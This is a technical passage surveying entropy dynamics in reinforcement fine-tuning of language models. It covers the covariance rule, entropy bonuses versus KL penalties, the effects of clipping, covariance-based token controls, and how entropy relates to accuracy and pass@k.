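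Take one position in a response, where token $v$ has logit $z_v$ and probability $p_v$. A small change $\Delta z$ in the logits changes the probabilities by

$$\Delta p_v\approx p_v\Big(\Delta z_v-\sum_u p_u\,\Delta z_u\Big).$$

These changes sum to zero, so the change in entropy is

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_v \Delta p_v\log p_v=-\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim p}\big(\log p_v,\ \Delta z_v\big).$$

Entropy falls when an update mostly raises the logits of tokens that are already likely. Going from logits to advantages takes an assumption about the update. Under the natural policy gradient each logit moves by $\eta A_v$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A_v$ the token's advantage, so

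$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim p}\big(\log p_v,\ A_v\big).$$

Under the ordinary policy gradient, likely tokens are sampled more often, so the logit of token $v$ changes by $\eta\,p_vA_v$, and $p_vA_v$ replaces $A_v$ in the covariance.

Suppose a policy gives one token 80% probability and another 20%. If the likely token earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, their advantages are 0.2 and −0.8. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is then +0.22, and entropy falls. Swapping the rewards makes the covariance −0.22, and entropy rises. The first case is more common because a fine-tuned language model tends to give good tokens higher probability.

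Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that raising the logit of token $k$ by $\varepsilon$ changes entropy by about $-\varepsilon\,p_k(H+\log p_k)$. Rewarding a token therefore lowers entropy if its probability is above $e^{-H}$ (0.61 in the 80/20 example) and raises entropy if it is below. A GRPO step also moves the logits of the other tokens, so the test becomes whether $p_k(H+\log p_k)$ is above its average under the policy. This test requires only the sampled token's advantage, whereas the covariance rule also requires the advantages of unsampled tokens. The two rules agree on average over tokens sampled from the policy.

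Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort the updates into four cases:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Because the policy mostly samples likely tokens, positive advantages tend to lower entropy and negative ones to raise it. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, using a seven-billion-parameter model with mathematics problems and a checker. Average token entropy at the end of training was 0.018 with ordinary GRPO, 0.015 without the negative-advantage tokens, and 0.88 without the positive-advantage tokens.

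A fall in entropy can be harmless. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) split the entropy of whole responses into uncertainty about success, variety among correct responses and variety among wrong ones. Suppose a policy is right half the time and chooses evenly among 100 correct responses and 10,000 wrong ones. Its whole-response entropy is 7.6. If it learns to choose evenly among only the correct responses, its entropy falls to 4.6, but it has lost none of those responses.

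Very low entropy is a problem because it stops learning. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, Shen (2025) proves that, for a simplified policy with a separate logit for every token in every context, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's total entropy. The updates therefore vanish as entropy approaches zero, even if the policy has not found good answers.

### Tests of the covariance rule

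Yu and colleagues tested the rule by training models with three and seven billion parameters on mathematics problems scored by a checker, using six reinforcement learning methods. Across the 11 runs that did not break down, the rule correctly predicted the direction of entropy change in 42 of 44 transitions between checkpoints. Its median error in the size of the change was 12.7%.

Jin and colleagues recorded both covariances, with $A_v$ and with $p_vA_v$, throughout five kinds of GRPO run and found that they correlated only weakly with the entropy changes that followed. They suspect the optimiser is responsible. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but language-model training normally uses AdamW, which rescales each weight's update according to its past gradients.

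Hao and colleagues also got poor results from the covariance estimate, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08 across three models. They attribute this to the assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own formula, which works position by position, reached 0.61 to 0.72. It also assumes a plain gradient step, so the optimiser probably doesn't fully explain the covariance estimate's poor results.

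Differences in what each test fed into the rule largely explain the conflict. Yu and colleagues used the measured logit changes over the entire vocabulary, so they tested the step from logits to entropy, which is little more than calculus. The other two tests started from advantages, so they also depended on how advantages turn into logit changes. The theory assumes that the logits at each position can change independently, but in a real network all positions share weights, and training on one text shifts the logits for others.

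The rule therefore explains well how entropy falls, but sampled advantages predict the next step poorly. The derivation does not depend on where the advantages come from, so the rule should also hold for reward models, but all three experiments used checkers and do not test this.

### A bonus in the loss or in the reward

A loss bonus adds $\alpha H_t$ at each position, usually averaged over the tokens in a batch. For example, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes a baseline of this kind with a coefficient of 0.001. A maximum-entropy reward instead adds $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the response's score. The average of this extra reward is $\alpha$ times the entropy of the whole response, which is also the expected sum of the token entropies:

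$$H(Y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t\Big].$$

The two methods thus measure closely related quantities, but only the maximum-entropy reward gives a token credit for entropy later in the response.

Suppose the first token either ends the response or leads to ten more tokens, each chosen from two options. That makes one short response and 1,024 long ones. If they all score the same, an entropy bonus in the loss leads to an even choice at every position, so the short response has a probability of 50%. A maximum-entropy reward makes all 1,025 responses equally likely, so the short one has a probability of about 0.1%.

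An entropy bonus summed over tokens creates an incentive to write longer responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one more random token can add as much as $\alpha\ln 50{,}000\approx10.8\,\alpha$ to the average reward. At $\alpha=0.1$ that is 1.08, more than the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer under a 0-or-1 checker.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, which uses a learned reward model, removes this incentive by dividing the entropy reward by the response's length. The division also weakens the term. In a 50-token response, a coefficient of 0.1 is equivalent to an undivided coefficient of 0.002 on the whole response's log-probability.

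### The best policy under each term

The effect of an entropy term is easiest to see from the policy that maximises the objective. Fix a prompt and treat the whole response as one action. With an entropy term, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\alpha\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y),$$

subject to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint, gives $r(y)-\alpha(\log\pi(y)+1)-\mu=0$, and so

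$$\pi^*(y)\propto\exp\big(r(y)/\alpha\big).$$

With a KL penalty in place of the entropy term, $\log\pi(y)$ becomes $\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ and the same steps give

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

The entropy solution does not depend on the reference model, the model that training started from. Two responses with equal rewards get equal probabilities, even if one is ordinary English and the other is a string of symbols that the reward model scores too highly. Under the KL penalty, two such responses keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model.

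Expanding the KL penalty shows how the two are related:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The penalty is an entropy bonus of strength $\beta$ plus a reward for text that the reference model finds likely. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the two parts separate coefficients, $\alpha$ for entropy and $\beta$ for reference likelihood. The best policy is then

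$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp\big(r(y)/\alpha\big).$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ recovers the KL penalty, and setting $\beta=0$ leaves only the entropy term. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same formula. When $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, responses to which the reference model assigns low probability get extra weight.

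Adding an entropy bonus to the usual KL penalty in RLHF can shift probability onto tokens that are very unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives one token 99.95% and spreads the rest evenly over 50,000 others, and the reward is the same for every token. The KL penalty alone leaves the first token at 99.95%. Adding an entropy bonus a tenth as strong as the penalty lowers it to 99.7%, and a bonus of equal strength lowers it to 17%.

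The entropy part of the KL penalty is weak at the usual settings. Reward model scores are on a log-odds scale, so if 80% of people prefer one of two responses, the score gap is $\ln 4$. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the preferred response by $4^{10}$, or about a million. Removing the penalty would leave even less diversity, so the reward is a more accurate explanation for the loss of diversity in RLHF. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is the cause, but their remedy still makes sense, because a separate entropy coefficient can increase variety without a stronger pull towards the reference model.

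To see how much that pull matters, suppose a response is a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000. One good token earns a reward of 1 and the other 49,999 earn 0. The KL penalty's reference model already gives the good token a probability of 90% and divides the rest evenly among the others.

| Strength ($\alpha$ or $\beta$) | Good token's probability, entropy term | Good token's probability, KL penalty |
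|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.08 | 84% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 31% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 96% |

At a strength of 0.1, the entropy term makes the good token $e^{10}\approx22{,}026$ times as likely as any single bad one. But there are 49,999 bad tokens, so the good token's probability is only $22{,}026/(22{,}026+49{,}999)$, or about 31%. A KL penalty of the same strength multiplies the reference model's odds for the good token by the same factor, raising them from 9 to 1 to about 198,000 to 1.

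For a fixed vocabulary and length, an entropy term is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model samples tokens uniformly at random. The difference between the two columns therefore comes entirely from the reference model, and a bad one reverses the result. If the reference model assigned the good token a probability of one in a million, the KL optimum at $\beta=0.1$ would be about 2%, well below the entropy term's 31%. A KL penalty preserves what the reference model has learned, but makes it harder to find good answers to which that model assigns very low probability.

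*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* also argues that a KL penalty limits drift, because the penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. An entropy reward grows as responses become less likely, and it does not pull the policy back towards the reference model. For example, if the policy and the reference model both give a piece of gibberish a probability of $10^{-100}$, the entropy reward for it at $\alpha=0.1$ is 23 and the KL term is zero.

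### Large vocabularies and long responses

In the single-token example, the good token's probability falls below 50% once $\alpha$ exceeds $1/\ln 49{,}999$, or about 0.092. Halving a coefficient of 0.1 makes the bonus nearly harmless, while doubling the coefficient almost eliminates the good token. A larger vocabulary lowers the threshold slowly, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of vocabulary size, but response length can have a much larger effect.

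The example extends to a task where exactly one response of $T$ tokens is correct and earns 1, and every other response earns 0. Here $\alpha=0.05$, which was safe for one token. With a maximum-entropy reward, the correct response shares probability with $50{,}000^T-1$ others. With a loss bonus, the token probabilities at each position settle in proportion to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the chance of eventual success after that token.

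| Length of correct response | Success, maximum-entropy reward | Success, loss bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 2 tokens | 16% | 99.98% |
| 100 tokens | About 0 | 99% |
| 500 tokens | About 0 | About 80% |
| 520 tokens | About 0 | About 0 |

The entropy bonus in the loss still works for much longer responses because the term at each position includes only that position's entropy. When it fails, it fails suddenly because errors compound. Mistakes late in the response lower the expected reward of a correct early token, so the bonus spreads the early probabilities more widely, which makes success even rarer.

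An entropy term is less harmful in real tasks, where many wordings are acceptable. Training also starts from a competent model and stops long before it reaches the optimum. The example shows which way the entropy term pushes the policy and how abruptly it can outweigh the reward, but its thresholds are not useful for choosing a coefficient.

Shen proves a more general bound. The reward that a nearly converged policy gives up is at most an optimisation error plus

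$$\alpha\,\ln\frac{\text{number of possible responses}}{\text{number of optimal responses}}.$$

The number of possible responses is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length, so its logarithm grows in proportion to length. For 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, one optimal response and $\alpha=0.001$, this term is 10.8. An upper bound that large is uninformative when the reward cannot exceed 1, but it does not prove that the bonus does harm. In a synthetic test with 100,000 actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal and did not help when five or fewer were.

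Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse the gradient of entropy in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*. The derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability is $-(1+\log p)$, which is largest for the least likely tokens. In the 152,064-token vocabulary of Qwen2.5-7B, they found that fewer than five tokens on average had a probability above one in a million. For every other token, the derivative is at least 12.8. They sum this derivative over the unlikely tokens and call the total a measure of instability. They argue that because the entropy bonus applies at every position, its combined effect on these tokens grows with vocabulary size times response length.

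Their sum greatly overstates the effect on the model, and they describe it as a diagnostic, separate from the parameter update. The model adjusts logits, and the entropy gradient for a logit is $-p(\log p+H)$, which shrinks towards zero as $p$ does. For a token with a probability of $10^{-10}$, it is about $2\times10^{-9}$. The optimal-policy formula gives a better reason for the same concern. No single unlikely token gets much probability, but there are so many that together they can outweigh the good ones.

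The concern about length still applies after this correction, because a response earns one reward however long it is, while the entropy term is added at every token. Averaging the loss over tokens does not help, because it scales down the reward and entropy parts of the gradient by the same factor.

In training runs with checkers, the usable range of entropy coefficients can be narrow. In Jin and colleagues' runs, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, an entropy bonus in the loss with a coefficient of 0.001 eased the entropy collapse, while 0.002 made entropy keep rising later in training. In a run reported by Hu and colleagues with a coefficient of 0.05, the policy degenerated into a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary. A coefficient that works early can also fail later. In one of Shen's GRPO runs with a fixed coefficient, entropy was stable at first but fluctuated sharply after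 step 200.

The KL penalty's optimum depends on vocabulary size and response length only through the reference model. If the reference model gives a good response 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ gives a good response 99.99% of the time, whether responses have ten tokens or ten thousand.

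## Keeping entropy in a useful range during training

The same entropy bonus can be too weak for one dataset and too strong for another. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mistral trained its first reasoning model, with automatic checks as the main source of reward. In a side experiment, the team trained a three-billion-parameter model on two datasets, each with the same entropy coefficient. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the dataset contained only mathematics problems, but rose far too high when it also included code. The team dropped the bonus and controlled entropy through PPO's clipping range instead.

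A likely reason is that the coefficient sets only the upward push on entropy. The downward push comes from the reward, and by the covariance rule its strength depends on how strongly advantages favour tokens that are already likely. This varies between datasets and changes as the policy learns.

### Collapse and explosion in the logs

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded entropy collapse in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models were trained on verifiable mathematics and code problems, with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps, rising to 94% and 93% by step 800.

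When entropy collapses, it drops steeply early in training and then stays near zero, and validation accuracy levels off at about the same time. Responses to the same prompt become nearly identical, so more groups have equal rewards and add nothing to the gradient.

Entropy can explode just as fast. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with a checker and an entropy coefficient of 0.005, and entropy exploded by step 40. A coefficient of 0.001 caused no explosion. Before training, the model concentrated its first-token probability on a few sensible words, and only a small fraction of positions had high entropy. After the explosion, the first-token distribution was nearly uniform over the vocabulary, almost every position had high entropy, and the text was largely meaningless. Jiang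 and colleagues suspect a chain reaction in which one odd token makes the next harder to predict, which would put long responses more at risk.

If entropy explodes in a run with a group baseline and no KL penalty, the run is unlikely to recover on its own. When every response to a prompt fails, all the advantages are zero, so only the entropy bonus still changes the policy.

### From a fixed coefficient to a target

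Jiang and colleagues' safe coefficient did little good. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% with the bonus and 44.2% without it. Jin and colleagues, whose runs with a coefficient of 0.002 had steadily rising entropy late in training, also tested an adaptive coefficient from the Skywork project. The user picks a target entropy $H^*$ and a step size $\kappa$, and at each training step $k$ the code applies

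$$\alpha_k=\begin{cases}c_k & \text{if } H_k<H^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad
c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+\kappa & \text{if } H_k<H^*\\ c_k-\kappa & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the coefficient in the loss and $c_k$ is a stored value that the code adjusts. With $\kappa=0.0001$, twenty consecutive steps with entropy below the target raise $c$ by 0.002. When entropy reaches the target, the bonus switches off at once and $c$ starts to fall.

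The stored value takes time to build up, so entropy can drop well below the target before the bonus is strong enough to reverse it. In Jin and colleagues' run, entropy fell sharply, then rose and fluctuated around the target. As written, the rule also lets $c$ become negative if entropy stays above the target for long. If entropy then fell too low, the negative "bonus" would push it down further, so the code should prevent $c$ from going below zero.

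Jiang and colleagues replace the bonus with a penalty on the squared distance from an anchor $H_a$, which they set to the model's entropy at the start of training. The gradient of this term is

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\gamma(\bar H-H_a)^2=2\gamma(H_a-\bar H)\,\nabla_\theta\bar H,$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty and $\bar H$ is the current entropy. This is the gradient of an ordinary bonus with coefficient $2\gamma(H_a-\bar H)$. The push grows with the gap and changes sign above the anchor, so it also counters an explosion, whereas the Skywork rule only switches itself off. If the reward keeps pushing entropy down, entropy will settle somewhat below the anchor, at the point where the two pushes balance.

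### Restricting the bonus to chosen tokens

An entropy target limits how much entropy the policy has, but not where. With an ordinary entropy bonus, the policy can still reach the target by spreading probability over thousands of useless tokens. Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, combines the anchor with two filters.

At each position, the first filter keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and computes entropy from them alone. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.05. With $p=0.9$, the set contains only the first three, so the highest possible entropy is $\ln 3\approx1.1$, compared with 10.8 for the full vocabulary. The rescaled probabilities depend only on the logits of those three tokens, so the entropy term no longer rewards raising the logits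 of the others.

The second filter keeps only the positions in the response where entropy is highest after the first filter. These tend to hold words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "Then" or "Once". Most other tokens complete a phrase, and making them less predictable would add errors without adding ideas.

On the same five benchmarks, SIREN reached an average accuracy of 46.1%, compared with 44.5% for the plain bonus. Scoring the most common of many answers to each problem widened the gap, to 54.6% against 49.2%. Much of this larger gap came from the two AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each, so the 6.7-point gain on AIME 2025 is a difference of two problems.

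### Why the two clipping limits have opposite effects

PPO normally uses one clip range $\epsilon$ in both directions. Asymmetric clipping uses separate lower and upper ranges, so a token's probability ratio can vary between $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ before clipping sets its gradient to zero.

Both limits mainly affect unlikely tokens. When a token's logit rises by a small amount, its log-probability rises by about $1-p$ times that amount. This factor is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1%, and 0.1 for one at 90%. A token above 83% cannot reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to exceed 100%.

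The upper limit therefore mostly blocks updates that would raise entropy by making unlikely tokens with positive advantages more likely, so a tight upper limit lowers entropy. The lower limit mostly blocks updates that would lower entropy by making unlikely tokens with negative advantages even rarer, so a tight lower limit raises entropy.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves the two effects in its title for a simplified policy that gives one token most of the probability, as language models usually do. In a three-billion-parameter model, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. The result does not hold for every policy, since clipping had little effect on entropy when training started from random weights, which give a nearly uniform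 distribution.

Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping by giving responses random rewards, which left nothing to learn. Entropy still fell with both clipping limits at the usual 0.2, because the upper limit had a stronger effect than the lower one.

They also checked whether the theory holds with a real optimiser. The covariance estimates in Jin and colleagues' runs may not have held with one. They trained a model for one step with AdamW, copied the model and the optimiser's internal state, and gave the copies the same second step with different clipping. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015.

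In *Magistral*, Rastogi and colleagues managed entropy by raising $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$. This kept entropy up on mathematics and let it fall at a moderate rate on mathematics plus code. They adjusted the limit by hand between 0.26 and 0.28 during the main run to keep entropy stable. They used 0.3 for a smaller model, which had far lower entropy because it had first learned to imitate worked solutions. Telling the model in the prompt to be "as casual and as long as you want" also raised its entropy.

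Clipping can steer entropy only if probability ratios reach the clipping limits, which normally takes several gradient steps per batch. *Magistral*'s main runs used one step per batch, but the model kept generating text while its weights changed, so its responses came from slightly older versions of the policy.

### Limiting high-covariance tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, apply the covariance rule to individual tokens. For each token $y_i$ in a batch, the code computes its contribution to the covariance between log-probability and advantage:

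$$C_i=\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi_\theta}\big)\big(A_i-\bar A\big),$$

where the bars denote batch averages. A large positive $C_i$ marks an update that should lower entropy.

Clip-Cov randomly picks a small number of tokens whose $C_i$ lies in a chosen range and sets their gradients to zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, gives a range of 1 to 5 and a share of 0.0002 of the batch, or 200 tokens in a million. KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest $C_i$. On those tokens, the penalty keeps the model close to the policy that generated the batch, not the reference model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* uses a penalty coefficient of 1.

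Cui and colleagues attribute entropy collapse mainly to likely tokens with high advantages, but at these settings Clip-Cov mostly acts on unlikely tokens in wrong answers, which makes it similar to a tighter lower clipping limit. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is 0. A token with a probability of 99% and an advantage of +1 contributes 0.29 to the covariance, while a token with a probability of 1% and an advantage of −1 contributes 4.3. With groups of eight, GRPO's advantages cannot exceed about 2.6, so a likely token contributes at most 0.8 and never enters the range in which Clip-Cov acts.

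Measurements by Yu and colleagues fit this. In models trained with GRPO, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 83% to 92% of the positive covariance in failed responses, but only about 10% in successful ones.

In Cui and colleagues' own tests with checkers, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high as under ordinary GRPO once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. *Recipe* (2025), the method's documentation in the open training library verl, lists average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks.

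| Model size | GRPO | Higher upper limit | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| 32 billion | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

Other groups have not reproduced the gain at seven billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 43.0% with Clip-Cov and 44.5% with KL-Cov, against 44.2% for a GRPO variant with no entropy control. Jin and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from either method. The larger improvement at 32 billion parameters remains the best evidence for the two methods, but neither group trained a model of that size.

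*What Broke & Why* reports a more practical success on an agent task where earlier attempts to control entropy had failed. With Clip-Cov, entropy oscillated at first and then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64.

In Yu and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter run with Clip-Cov, accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, was still 60.8% at step 3,600. By step 4,000 it had dropped to 0.2%, and it never recovered. Over the same period, responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly all responses were failing, so most updates had no differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov, which only removes gradients, had almost none left to remove. Each method was run only once, so the cause could lie elsewhere, but response length and the share of properly finished answers are worth logging alongside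 entropy.

### Reweighting advantages and updating less often

Jin and colleagues found that positive-advantage tokens drive entropy collapse, which suggests controlling entropy through the reward part of the loss. Their method, positive-advantage reweighting, multiplies the loss on those tokens by a weight $w$, kept between 0 and 1. In the version that adjusts $w$ according to entropy, $w$ starts at 0. After each step, the code lowers it by 0.05 if entropy is below the target and raises it by 0.05 otherwise, within those bounds.

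Unlike an entropy bonus, this method never rewards entropy directly, but setting the weight to 0 can still reduce accuracy. Jin and colleagues found this when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages, both in their main model and in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model's entropy rose to 2.18.

They compared this method with most of the other controls on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a checker and 16 responses per prompt. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy is the share of single attempts that succeed, and pass@64 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

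| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Not listed | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, two updates | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| GRPO, four updates (also used in all rows below) | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ raised to 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
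| $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ lowered to 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Adaptive coefficient, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| Adaptive coefficient, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Positive-advantage reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

The clipping rows match Park and colleagues' theory. Loosening the upper limit raised entropy, and loosening the lower limit reduced it slightly. Removing both limits raised entropy, which is consistent with the upper limit having the larger effect. But raising the upper limit doesn't set a target for entropy. With $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ at 0.28, entropy kept rising during training, so someone has to monitor it and adjust the limit, as Rastogi and colleagues did.

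More updates per batch amplified the effect of clipping on entropy, which fell faster with the default limits and rose faster with the higher upper limit. They also raised the reward on the training problems, but test accuracy gained less than one point and pass@64 fell by three. On the Llama model, test accuracy dropped from 26.0% with one update to 21.4% with four. Going back to one update per batch is therefore the simplest remedy for entropy collapse, though it gives fewer gradient steps from the same generated text.

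Reweighting had the highest accuracy, but it beat plain GRPO by only 0.7 points, and by 0.3 on the Llama model. Pass@64 is also a coarse measure, since solving one more AIME problem adds 0.7 points to the average. As a control, Jin and colleagues zeroed the gradients of randomly chosen positive-advantage tokens, as many as Clip-Cov removes, and got almost the same accuracy as Clip-Cov (44.9%). Clip-Cov kept more entropy and had a higher pass@64, so choosing tokens by covariance may help variety more than accuracy.

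### Does higher entropy mean better exploration?

Cui and colleagues make the strongest claim for a link between entropy and performance. In their runs, the validation score $R$ followed the curve

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

with two fitted constants for each model and dataset. With $a=20$ and $b=60$, for instance, the score is 27 at an entropy of 0.5, 38 at 0.1 and 40 at zero. The model cannot go above 40, because there is no entropy left to lose. Curves fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models predicted the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. GRPO, RLOO and a third method all followed the same curve. Cui and colleagues conclude that training trades entropy for performance.

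The curve is useful for forecasting a run with no entropy control, but it doesn't show that the fall in entropy causes the gain. In such runs entropy steadily falls as the score rises, so a smooth curve will connect them whatever the cause. In Park and colleagues' random-reward runs, entropy fell although the rewards contained no information. In Jin and colleagues' run with an adaptive coefficient, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising while entropy stayed near its starting value, and final accuracy was higher than in the run without the coefficient. Cui and colleagues themselves note that patterns have differed with other models and with training on other models' responses.

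Yu and colleagues compared six methods at two model sizes, using a checker throughout. The accuracy ranking did not match the entropy ranking. At three billion parameters, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy and one of the lowest final entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy at that size and scored lower, but it was the most accurate method at seven billion parameters.

Distinguishing accuracy from pass@k resolves much of this disagreement. One policy might solve half of all problems every time and the rest never, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have 50% accuracy, but as k grows, the first policy's pass@k stays at 50% while the second's approaches 100%. The second policy also has more to gain from further training, because it has some correct answers to learn from on every problem.

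In Jin and colleagues' published averages for the 17 runs with four updates per batch, including several not in the table, final entropy has a rank correlation of about 0.8 with pass@64 and about −0.05 with accuracy. Park and colleagues found the same pattern across 15 combinations of clipping limits on school mathematics, where higher entropy went with higher pass@32 but had no clear relation to average accuracy. In their seven-billion-parameter runs, removing the upper clipping limit raised pass@32 from 53.5% to 58.5%, while accuracy hardly changed (38.0% and 38.2%). Results on MATH500 also became much less consistent between the three runs, so removing the limit is riskier than raising it.

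An entropy collapse can therefore do harm that ordinary accuracy figures don't show. GTPO, a GRPO variant in Yu and colleagues' comparison, drove entropy almost to zero early in training. Its seven-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH500 when always choosing the most likely token, close to GRPO's 71.8%, but its pass@64 was 89.6%, compared with 93.0% for GRPO and 94.8% for the model before training. Narrow training data can have a similar effect. Jin and colleagues trained on 616 problems of similar kinds and got slightly better accuracy than with the full 17,000, but pass@64 was almost five points lower.

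The link between entropy and pass@64 holds for the kind of problem the model trained on. When Jin and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on coding and instruction following, the rank correlation between entropy and pass@64 across the same 17 runs was about −0.5. The correlation between entropy and accuracy can also change sign between models. On instruction following, it was 0.63 for the Qwen model and −0.83 for the Llama model, although the Llama figure is based on only a few runs.

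High entropy can also be a sign that the policy is likely to answer incorrectly. In all 12 of Yu and colleagues' main comparisons, average token entropy was higher in failed responses than in successful ones, and in 10 of them the difference was statistically clear even between responses to the same question. Some of the entropy that an entropy bonus preserves is therefore uncertainty in responses that would have been wrong anyway.

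The number of different ways a model still solves a problem after training is a better measure of exploration. Yu and colleagues grouped valid correct solutions by strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, in which rare ones count for less. This number fell in every trained model they could assess, to between 84% and 99.9% of its value before training. Models that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, but this is only suggestive because there were just five or six models at each size.

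Low entropy also makes a model overconfident. After GRPO training, Jin and colleagues' model gave higher probabilities to both its correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between them narrowed. A positive entropy coefficient reduced this effect, and a negative one made it worse.

### Learned reward models and open-ended replies

Apart from Park and colleagues' random-reward runs, the training runs in this section used automatically checked rewards, so they don't establish which control works best in RLHF. Zheng and colleagues did try an entropy bonus with a learned reward model for dialogue. Clipping and the covariance rule should affect entropy in the same way in RLHF, since they depend on the size and sign of the advantages and not on the source of the rewards. But the settings will probably need to change, because a reward model's graded scores rarely tie, so nearly every group changes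 the policy, and because the usual KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus. A coefficient or target from a mathematics run with no KL penalty would be a poor starting point.

The purpose of entropy is also less clear in a chat model. A high pass@64 is useful only if there is a way to recognise the right answer among many, and most users see only one reply. Variety is still valuable when people want several ideas or when a question has more than one reasonable answer, but token entropy is a rough guide to that kind of variety. In Jin and colleagues' runs, token entropy had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the share of distinct word sequences in the responses, but a model can raise that share by giving the same answer in different words.

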